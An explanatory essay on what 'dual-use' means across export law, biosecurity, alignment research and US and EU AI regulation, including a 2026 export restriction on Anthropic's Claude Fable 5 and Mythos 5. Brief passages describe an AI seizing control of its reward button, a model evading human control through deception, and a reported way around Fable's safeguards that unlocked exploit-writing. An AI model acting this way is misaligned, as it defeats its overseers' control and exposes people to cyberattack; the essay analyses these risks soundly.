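# Dual-use technology and AI risk: what the label shows and what it leaves open

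## What does it mean to call a technology dual-use?

A technology is dual-use when people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Nuclear technology is the usual example, because it can produce both electricity and bombs. The term developed in export law, where it refers more narrowly to items with both civilian and military applications. It then spread to the life sciences and later to artificial intelligence (AI). Writers on AI now apply it to trained models, to safety research that also makes AI systems more powerful, and to almost any discovery on the way to more advanced AI.

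These meanings overlap, but a technology can be dual-use under one and not under another. Some apply to a machine, others to a research finding or a whole line of work. They also differ in who has to act before harm follows, and in how much an observer must know to apply the term. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, compared nuclear, biological and information technology and found no single definition that suited all three. Work on AI safety has since added two more meanings.

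### Civilian and military use

In November 1949 the United States and a group of West European allies agreed on the framework for a Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods out of the Communist bloc. It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report for the US Congress, CoCom was not based on a treaty, had no enforcement power, and worked in secret.

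CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, for nuclear materials and equipment, and for industrial goods. Members seldom argued about the first two because the military purpose of the items on them was plain. Most of the committee's business came from the industrial list, which held jet engines, air traffic control equipment, computers and other goods that were civilian in name but had military potential. These were the "dual-use items", a leftover category of goods that were not weapons but that the allies still hesitated to sell.

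The size of that residue depended on politics as much as on engineering. CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958. The 1979 chapter attributes these changes to the state of East-West relations and to European members who wanted more trade.

The term "dual-use" appears in the 1979 chapter and again in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), where dual-use items account for most of the trade matters before CoCom. Both uses predate 1993, the earliest date to which Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) could trace the term in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*.

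Current definitions resemble those from the Cold War. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013) defines an item as dual-use if it has civil applications as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones. (The EAR are the US Export Administration Regulations.) The European Union's definition, as given in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, covers software and technology as well as physical goods. The US regulations also apply to purely civilian items and some purely military ones, so not everything they control is dual-use.

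Export law classifies items as dual-use, and harm follows when a hostile state, an army or a terrorist group obtains one and uses it for military ends. The University of Manchester's *Who decides what is classed as dual use* tells researchers that classification depends purely on technical specifications, whatever end use they intend. Officials consider the customer at a separate stage. Firms that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask CoCom for an exception, and the American officials who judged these requests looked at the proposed end use, the end user and whether the buyer could get the item elsewhere. A computer could therefore stay on the list as dual-use and still be sold lawfully to a buyer in the East. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

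Calling a technology dual-use in this sense does not imply that its military use is bad. According to *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty*, the same concept also underpinned US procurement policies that encouraged the armed forces to adopt more civilian technology, and those policies treated dual use as an advantage. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens give current examples of military uses of quantum technology, including navigation devices that keep working when an enemy jams GPS and brain scanners for service personnel who have been exposed to blasts. Someone who objects to all military research will still object to these uses, but that objection needs an argument beyond the dual-use classification.

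### Beneficial and harmful use

Biologists worried about the consequences of their work well before they called it dual-use. In 1975, a conference at Asilomar proposed a moratorium on genetic engineering. According to *Dual-use decision making*, two events in 2001 brought the dual-use dilemma to policymakers' attention. Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox that killed all the mice without prior immunity, all the vaccinated mice and 60% of those with genetic resistance. The work could be used to control rodent plagues, but it also suggested how someone might modify a related poxvirus that spreads among humans. Later that year, an unknown sender mailed letters laced with anthrax to US senators and media figures, infecting twenty-two people and killing five of them.

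The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) gave the dilemma its standard form, in which the same technologies can serve both human betterment and bioterrorism. Under CoCom, the main distinction had been between civilian and military uses, but now it was between good and bad ones. Concern had also moved from technologies to research, a shift that *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* traces to this report. A customs officer can stop a jet engine at a border, but the mousepox result was knowledge available to anyone who could read the paper.

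In this second sense, the label usually applies to a finding or a project, and harm usually follows only if someone other than the researcher acts. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* distinguishes the scientists who do the original work from the individuals, groups or governments who later repurpose it, and defines misuse as any unethical or malicious application, whether civilian or military. This definition includes a poisoning by someone with no military ties but excludes a military field hospital's harmless use of the same work.

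An observer therefore has to know more than a technology's specifications. Harris contrasts definitions based on a technology's inherent characteristics, as in export law and nuclear policy, with definitions based on its users and context of use. She puts the 2004 formula in the second group. Whether the mousepox result could lead to harm depends partly on virology, because it matters how similar the human viruses are, and partly on whether anyone has both the skill and the wish to try.

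Specialists disagree on whether the harm must be deliberate. The National Research Council had bioterrorism in mind. Harris reports a broader proposal from analysts at the University of Maryland, who would include research that causes harm inadvertently. The difference matters for gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen to give it new abilities, such as spreading through the air. An entry on the EA Forum, an online forum of the effective altruism movement, says such work could give malicious people the means to make a worse pathogen, or could let one escape by accident. The same entry gives asteroid deflection as an example outside biology, since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, by design or by mistake.

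Because this sense is so broad, regulators soon narrowed it. They use the term *dual-use research of concern* for life-science research whose results people could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The phrase appeared in the title of the US government's 2024 oversight policy. The 2026 replacement, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, drops it from the title and bars federal funding for specified kinds of research, including dangerous gain-of-function work.

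### Advancing alignment and capabilities

AI researchers who worry about the long-run dangers of their field use "dual-use" in a sense that a virologist would not recognise, based on a distinction between two kinds of work.

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It is needed because developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and a system can do well in training while learning something other than what they meant. *Capabilities research* makes AI systems able to do more, such as solve harder problems, work longer without help or handle unfamiliar material, whatever goals they serve. Most of the AI industry spends most of its time on capabilities research.

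In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Charlie Steiner (2023) observes that people in AI safety often call a technology dual-use when it advances both alignment and AI capabilities. His example is robustness. Suppose a research group's alignment plan relies on a system behaving properly when it meets unusual inputs, and the group publishes a method for achieving this. Another developer could then use the method to make a product perform well in new domains and ignore the rest of the plan.

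Here, "dual-use" describes a technique or a line of research. Other developers could take a useful method and build something stronger with it, even if they have no bad intentions. Understanding why anyone would count that as harm requires distinguishing two ways AI can go wrong.

*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with a technology. Fraudsters misuse a language model when they have it write convincing letters, as do attackers who have it write malicious code. In both cases, the system does what its user wants. The biologists of 2004 worried about the same danger from a different technology.

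*Loss of control* is harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The closest parallel in biology is a laboratory escape. Steiner gives the classic example of a system that earns a reward whenever a human presses a button. While the system is weak, it can get the button pressed only by doing the task. A much more capable system could find that taking control of the button is more reliable, even though nobody involved intends harm. On this view, an advance in capabilities is dangerous in itself if it comes before anyone knows how to build a system that would leave the button alone. A safety technique that speeds up capabilities therefore has a downside even when every user is honest.

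The label "dual-use" also applies to *cognitive augmentation*, which means using AI tools, brain devices, drugs or genetics to improve people's ability to think. Its supporters in AI safety hope it would help researchers solve alignment sooner. But a drug or device that improves reasoning improves it on every subject, so engineers could also use it to build more capable AI systems.

Applying this third sense seems to require knowing only how far a piece of work advances alignment and how far it advances capabilities. Steiner complains that people often measure both locally. For example, they may call a method dual-use because it makes today's chatbots both better at following instructions and more useful, without connecting either gain to the chances of aligning a *superintelligent* AI, one far beyond human ability. A further problem is how to weigh one gain against the other. Ideas such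 as differential technological development (speeding up the technologies that reduce risk relative to those that raise it) are an answer to that problem.

### The tech-tree sense

Steiner's own proposal starts from a game. Players face a *tech tree*, a diagram from strategy video games in which each technology unlocks others. The better a player has mastered the prerequisites, the faster the next technology unlocks. Several versions of superintelligent AI are at the far end of the tree. The yellow ones are good for humanity and the red ones are not. As soon as anyone unlocks one of these versions, the hastiest researchers start to build it. To win, humanity must reach a yellow technology before a red one.

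This would be easy if you were the only player, but the other players make it difficult. Some are curious and want to unlock as much as possible. Some want profit and pursue the green technologies, which are commercial products. Some rush to the nearest superintelligent AI without checking its colour. Others want a yellow one, as you do, but you have trouble coordinating with them.

Steiner defines a *good* technology as one that would improve the chances of winning if somebody unlocked it for free, given the present state of the game and the policies of the players. A *bad* one would reduce them. In symbols, write W for the event that yellow comes first, s for the state of the tree and π for the players' policies. Then a technology t is good when

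P(W | s with t unlocked, π) > P(W | s, π)

and bad when the inequality runs the other way. A technology is dual-use in the tech-tree sense when it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies.

This sense of dual-use differs from the nuclear one because it depends on π. Enrichment equipment can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs, and an engineer can establish this from the equipment alone, without predicting what governments will do next. Nobody can do that in the tech-tree case. Suppose a technique's only important consequence is that it makes some later tool possible. If careful groups would pick up that tool first, unlocking it improves the odds and the tool is good; if reckless groups would, the tool is bad. Whether the technique leads to good things, bad things or both can therefore change even when the technique and its place on the tree stay the same.

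The biological sense falls somewhere between these two. It requires a fairly modest judgement about other people, which is whether someone could misuse the technology. Steiner's sense requires a forecast of what a whole field will do, including people who mean well.

A technology can be dual-use in this sense and still be good or bad on balance, because the label covers only where the technology leads, not the change in the odds described by the inequality. Steiner thinks researchers have to accept some dual use as a common side effect of useful work, but should sometimes give up a project that looks safe and profitable when judged by its immediate consequences. The label is also very hard to apply with confidence, because no one has the real tree. Publication changes the tree, since other people build on what they read, and politics and each laboratory's particular strengths change it too.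 Steiner therefore treats dual use as a way to prompt researchers to imagine other uses of their work. He suggests they ask whether other people would also like to use it, and how it might be used for purposes unrelated to alignment.

Of the four senses, only the tech-tree sense is defined directly in terms of the outcome that AI safety researchers care about. Nobody can apply it reliably, which is a fair objection to it as a classification and makes it useless to customs officers. But a label that is easier to apply would omit this uncertainty without resolving it.

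### One method under four definitions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI models. People compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the first model to produce answers that score well with the second. This lets developers teach behaviour they could not write down as rules, such as being helpful without being rude. Is RLHF dual-use?

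RLHF is probably dual-use under the wording of export law, since a defence ministry can tune a model to its officers' preferences as a shop can to its customers'. But the same is true of a great deal of general-purpose software. An official who wanted to put RLHF on a control list would also struggle to say what to list, because it is a procedure and lacks the specifications that a jet engine or a computer has. Its military value lies almost entirely in the model it is applied to.

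RLHF is more clearly dual-use in the life-science sense. It steers a model towards whatever the people giving feedback reward, so raters can use it to make a model answer honestly and refuse dangerous requests, and a gang can use it to make a model lie persuasively. The harm requires somebody with that aim, so this is a case of misuse. It is much more doubtful that RLHF would count as research *of concern*, because a criminal cannot directly misapply the method on its own and also needs a capable model. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) argue in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that powerful generative AI research belongs in that category, but the potential for misuse they point to is in the models.

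RLHF is a textbook example of dual-use technology in the third sense. Researchers developed it for alignment, to get complicated human preferences into an AI system, and the resulting systems proved very lucrative. As Steiner says, alignment is itself a kind of capability, because even a brilliant system is useless to its owner if it does not do what the owner wants. Any alignment research with direct applications therefore counts as dual-use, so the label cannot help a researcher choose between two such projects. Abstract work, such as research on what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with human values, does not fall under the label because other developers have less use for it.

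Only the tech-tree sense leaves the question open. RLHF leads to good technologies if such methods, or what researchers learn from them, carry over to systems far more capable than today's. It leads to bad ones if the money it brings in pays for larger models before anyone understands how to make them safe. Steiner is somewhat reassured that a motivation system sophisticated enough to make bad AI feasible could presumably also serve in a good one. He thinks this reduces the threat but does not remove it, because commercial incentives can take effect first. RLHF's actual effect on the pace of AI is disputed, and studying the algorithm more closely will not settle the dispute, because the effect depends on which companies were ready to sell the result, what they did with the revenue, and whether someone else would have developed the method a year or two later.

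## How did AI come to be called dual-use, and what does the law attach to the label?

A February 2018 report argued that AI in general is a dual-use technology. Lawmakers later made rules for finished models, the files that store them and the chips that run them, but they have mostly left training methods such as RLHF unregulated.

### The Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes AI as dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". Both harmless and harmful tasks need intelligence, so a technology that automates such tasks will serve both. Software that finds flaws in programs can help an engineer repair them or an attacker exploit them. A drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. Brundage and colleagues doubted that researchers could simply avoid work of this sort.

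The label is so broad here that it fits nearly everything in the field and doesn't help anyone identify which parts to worry about. The report is more informative about how AI changes an attack. Its example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This takes skilled labour, which is expensive, so criminals have had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and sending many crude ones. A system that can do the research and the writing lets them send many convincing ones. Such a system would also have been hard to keep from spreading, because many researchers published their code and other groups often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks.

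"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" compared AI with chemistry, biology, cryptography and nuclear technology, and asked which of those fields' norms would carry over. It drew most on computer security, where someone who discovers a serious flaw gives the software's developers time to fix it before telling the public. It also used biology's debate over gain-of-function research as a model of how a field might debate what to disclose. It called for research on "central access", in which customers use a system that stays on the provider's computers. It offered these as ideas to investigate, and warned companies not to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for ordinary commercial secrecy.

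Central access is now the usual way to sell the most capable models. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the report, were at OpenAI in 2018 and later helped found Anthropic, which sells its Claude models this way. In 2026 the US government used export law to restrict access to a particular Anthropic model, the first time it had done this to any company.

The report covered only deliberate harm, leaving out accidents and races in which developers neglect safety to get ahead of one another. American law soon used "dual-use" to cover more than deliberate harm.

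### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which created a legal category of AI model called the *dual-use foundation model*. To qualify, a model must be trained on broad data, generally without hand-labelled examples, and have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It must also be useful in a wide range of contexts and perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety.

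The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its safeguards stopped users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

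The third example, loss of control, differs from the others because a model that deceives its overseers can cause harm without anyone misusing it, and it has no separate civilian and military versions. The definition also never mentions a benefit. Its drafters assumed that a broadly capable model would be useful, so in practice "dual-use" meant "capable enough to be dangerous".

The government wanted to hear about models before their release, but nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and included provisional ones. These covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A company training such a model had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's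 weights (its parameters, stored as a file), how it protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. The company did not need permission to train or release the model.

A common approximation for the number of training operations, C, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of *tokens*, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has about 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the general threshold. The line was meant for the next generation of models.

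President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and the reporting duty went with it.

### Open weights and the guidance on misuse

The order had also asked the Commerce Department about models with *open weights*, which anyone can download. A person who has the weights can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. These risks would make open-weight models the obvious candidates for restriction if the dual-use label implied it.

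The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, answered in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but it did not rule out restrictions later. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights add beyond what closed models and other existing tools already allow. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. A company could therefore still release the weights of a model publicly, even if the model met the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

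Another Commerce agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drafted voluntary guidance on managing misuse. It advised developers to forecast how people might misuse a model, protect the weights from theft, test before release, and watch for misuse afterwards. By then, the larger developers were writing their own risk thresholds. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The order that had called for the guidance was revoked days later, before NIST had finalized it.

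### Chips and weights in export law

Export controls have lasted longer. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. These chips suit the CoCom method because few firms can make them and officials can list them by performance.

The list has nonetheless changed with politics, as CoCom's did. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau.

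Model weights were harder to fit into export controls. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added weights to the control list for the first time. BIS described the new entry as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", and the entry used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed dangers including powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also gave a commercial and strategic aim, that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

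The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), shows how much is required to control a file. US jurisdiction extended to covered model weights produced abroad if the data centre used controlled American hardware, and to later fine-tuned versions of those weights. Approved data centres had to keep covered weights on dedicated devices. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the model, because a thief with enough time can copy a file even through a slow connection.

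The same data-centre guidelines did not stop a developer from deliberately publishing weights, and export law generally does not cover published information. An American company would have needed a licence to send a covered file to a firm in India, but not to post it online for everybody. The rule was meant to protect a lead, and a model that every rival can download provides none. For the same reason, the threshold was adjustable, so that it could rise as open models improved. But anyone who took "dual-use" to identify the models most open to misuse would expect tighter controls on open weights, since criminals can retrain them most easily.

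The rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The entry for weights remained in the regulations until BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It directed three agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and set the score that would make a model a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers could volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*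 (2026) advised them to allow for that period in their release plans. The order expressly created no power to license models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding any foreign person to have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export powers against a specific frontier model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

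Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable was on general sale, with safeguards against misuse, including cyberattacks. Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a limited group. According to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a warning from another American company led to the letter. The company told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards that gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

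Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It described the bypass as narrow, saying that a user had asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that rival models could find them without any bypass. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent procedure. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders could not check either side's account of the danger.

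The legal grounds were also open to question. The department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for using the diversion rule, but it finds no precedent for applying that rule to every foreigner. The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. But three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had led the industry to believe that remote use of software is not an export, because the customer receives neither the program nor the technology behind it.

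One way around that difficulty is to treat a model's answer as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. An essay in the Harvard Law Review credits this suggestion to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, but objects that the letter named the models without identifying any controlled items that their answers would help make. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

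The controls were short-lived. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from them, but only for Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. On 30 June it told Anthropic that neither model needed a licence any longer, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

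Under the 2023 definition, a model could be dual-use regardless of its safeguards. But the controls in June 2026 seem to have depended almost entirely on safeguards. They began after a reported flaw in the safeguards and ended after Anthropic strengthened them. The exemption for Mythos depended on who would use it. The underlying model did not change during this period, and the case for calling it dual-use did not change either.

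Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) contrasts the episode with the administration's stated reason for dropping the Diffusion Rule, that it would have stifled innovation. The article suggests that without broader safety legislation, the department may have no tool except private letters of this kind. A public control with technical parameters would at least let other developers know whether they could face similar restrictions, and Mayer Brown notes that export law already has a holding category that BIS could use to publish one.

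### Renting the chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can rent time on one in another country. BIS blocked much of this rental with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

The rule measures chips by *total processing performance*, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million of these units to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch, as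 cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule counts linked data centres together and exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social networks.

The requirement can also arise long after a sale. A data centre in a third country that installed its chips lawfully needs authorisation once it takes on Chinese customers above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates too, except for deals among approved firms.

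BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export law. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing that it needed one. In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That is a fair description of the policy, because a ban on buying chips has little effect on a company that can rent access to them. Whether the existing statute allows the control is a separate question. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule.

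Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also removed the entry for model weights. US export law therefore lists the chips and restricts who may rent them in bulk, but it no longer lists the models trained on them. The legal theory behind the June letter could still support another letter.

### The European Union keeps two laws

The EU's AI Act uses the term *systemic risk*, and the EU has never made "dual-use" a category of AI model. A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could seriously damage, for instance, public health, safety or fundamental rights across the Union. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious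 incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Dual-use goods come under a separate law, Regulation 2021/821, the source of the EU definition given earlier. It controls exports from the EU through a list of items and some powers over unlisted items with a dangerous end use. A model is not added to that list just because it is classified as having systemic risk under the AI Act.

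Llama 3.1 falls into some of these categories and not others. It was trained with roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it above the European line for systemic risk but below the American line for reporting. The 2025 export entry did not cover it, both because it was too small and because it was already public.

An advantage of the European arrangement is that a regulator in Brussels can require safety tests without deciding whether a model has military value, and a customs authority can refuse an export without deciding whether the product is safe for consumers. But the arrangement leaves a gap for a model that is safe enough to sell in Europe and also useful to a hostile army. Export officials have to deal with such a model through their general powers.

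### Does a computing threshold find the dangerous models?

Computing power is an attractive measure for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. It is expensive, so a high threshold exempts most universities and small firms. More computing power has also tended to produce more capable models, and a model that can do very little is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

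However, this relation is loose, and it gets looser each year as better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing. Developers can also add ability after training by giving a model software tools or more time to reason. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula above gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3, and reported results in mathematics and programming close to those of o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. A threshold meant to catch the most capable models would have missed R1.

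A single threshold also doesn't reflect what a model has learned. For this reason, the 2023 order set a threshold a thousand times lower for biological data. But the lower threshold covers harmless protein models as well as worrying ones, and the order set no separate threshold for cyberattacks or deception, the other dangers it listed.

Regulators can reply that they never claimed to measure danger by computing power. The 10²⁶ figure was provisional. The AI Act treats its figure as a presumption that a provider may contest, and lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as its abilities and number of users. On this view, computing power only determines who has to answer questions, and regulators use the answers to judge whether there is a problem.

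That defence is good when crossing the threshold leads to a report or a safety test, because a company wrongly included loses only some time and one wrongly missed can be added later. It is much weaker when crossing the threshold means needing a licence that the government may refuse, because the threshold itself can then keep a harmless model from its customers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have used 10²⁶ as a threshold for licences, whereas the 2023 order had used the same number only to collect information.

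General capability is only a slightly better test than computing power. It is closer to what people fear, but a model that is excellent at helping programmers is also, with few changes, good at finding exploitable flaws, so every leading model will qualify. The tests ordered in June 2026 are narrower because they measure cyber abilities directly. Classifying them may keep attackers from learning what to look for, but it also makes it hard for developers to predict the results and for anyone outside government to dispute them. A test of the model alone would have given the same result for Fable on 12 June, when the Commerce Department restricted it, and on 30 June, when the department lifted the restriction.

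## Why does the label leave the question of concern open?

Under the broadest definition, a technology is dual-use if people can use it for both good and harm, which covers almost everything. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, points out that people have always been able to stab each other with scissors, and that nails, batteries, timers and mobile phones can all go into a home-made bomb. He argues that if a possible bad use were enough, the category would be "unmanageably large" and no government could realistically control what was in it.

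The universality objection is that the label fits both kitchen scissors and uranium enrichment, so it doesn't show which of them to worry about more. The label also leaves out some very dangerous things. Forge does not count sarin or samples of smallpox as dual-use because they have no significant good use, although a laboratory might learn something from them. They still need guarding.

The label does show that a ban would sacrifice some benefit. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) speaks of a dilemma for this reason. Research that promotes health may also give someone the means to kill innocent people, and a scientist who abandons it to prevent the killing gives up the health benefit too. But a ban on scissors would also sacrifice their benefits, and nobody finds it difficult to decide whether to ban them.

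### Two faulty inferences

People draw opposite conclusions from the label, and both conclusions go beyond what it supports. The first argument treats dual use as a sign of danger:

1. People can use technology T to cause harm as well as good.
2. Therefore T is dangerous and needs special care.

The "dual-use" label tells readers that people can use a technology to cause harm as well as good, but not everything that can be used to cause harm is dangerous enough to need special care. For example, people can injure someone with scissors, but scissors aren't dangerous enough to need special care.

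The mistake does practical harm. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) describes people using "dual use" as a moral accusation, which suggests that a researcher is reckless and makes colleagues less willing to discuss risks. It also describes people using the term as a shortcut to broad restrictions without careful analysis. On its account, the concept helps clarify what is at stake but does not settle what to prohibit or permit.

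The second argument treats dual use as a reason to relax:

1. People can use every technology to cause harm.
2. T is a technology, so T is no different from the rest in this respect.
3. Therefore T needs no special care.

Using the dual-use label to judge how much care AI needs relies on an unstated premise that all dual-use technologies need the same amount of care. Scissors and uranium enrichment are both dual-use, but no government treats them the same way.

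Some notation makes the gap in both arguments easier to see. Let h(T) be the harm to expect from T, counting both how likely each harmful use is and how bad it would be. Let c be the level of expected harm above which special care is worth its cost. Ignoring the benefits, the label tells us only that

h(T) > 0

whereas the question of concern is whether

h(T) > c.

The dual-use label shows that a technology could do some harm, but the threshold for concern is well above zero, so the label doesn't show that the technology meets it. The fact that every technology could do some harm doesn't show that this one falls short of the threshold either, because technologies can differ enormously in how much harm they could do.

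Adding a premise about the size of h(T) would repair either argument. The repaired argument may well be sound, but its conclusion then depends almost entirely on the new premise, which needs evidence about the particular technology. The next section covers the criteria people use to supply that premise.

### An exchange about AI-assisted thinking

These arguments are easily confused with better ones, as shown by a 2023 comment thread under *Cyborgism*, a post that proposes speeding up alignment research with AI tools that a human steers throughout. One reader objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person stays in control of the "cyborg" they form with an AI.

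Another commenter thought this mattered mainly to the individual, who might not want to become a cyborg if it meant no longer being themselves. On "the strategic level", the commenter accepted that augmentation with a passive AI was not an alignment risk "(any more than any technology is)". The commenter added, "My worry is the 'dual use technology' section." That section of the post discusses the danger that capabilities researchers will adopt the same tools and speed up AI research in general.

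The commenter's two claims concern different harms. If they concerned the same one, the commenter would be making both faulty inferences, dismissing the risk because every technology has it and then worrying because this technology is dual-use, which every technology is too. The first claim is about whether the person and the tool together might end up pursuing goals that the person does not have. A passive AI has no goals of its own, so the commenter put this risk at the ordinary level. The second claim is about what other people might build with the tool. The first risk can be low while the second is high.

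Computer chips are a simpler case of the same combination. The US government restricts exports of the most advanced chips because of what buyers could build with them, and this is consistent with thinking that a chip has essentially no chance of developing aims of its own.

The comment makes much better sense if "alignment risk" has the narrower meaning. The commenter's claims would conflict only if the phrase meant anything that makes a good outcome from AI less likely. Faster capabilities research could then be an alignment risk in itself, and the commenter could not worry that the tools speed up that research while calling their alignment risk ordinary.

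The phrase "any more than any technology is" does not have to be an instance of the second faulty inference either. It is a claim that these tools pose no more risk than other technologies, which is the kind of premise the faulty version lacks. That claim could be wrong, and the reader who raised the question of control would presumably say it is.

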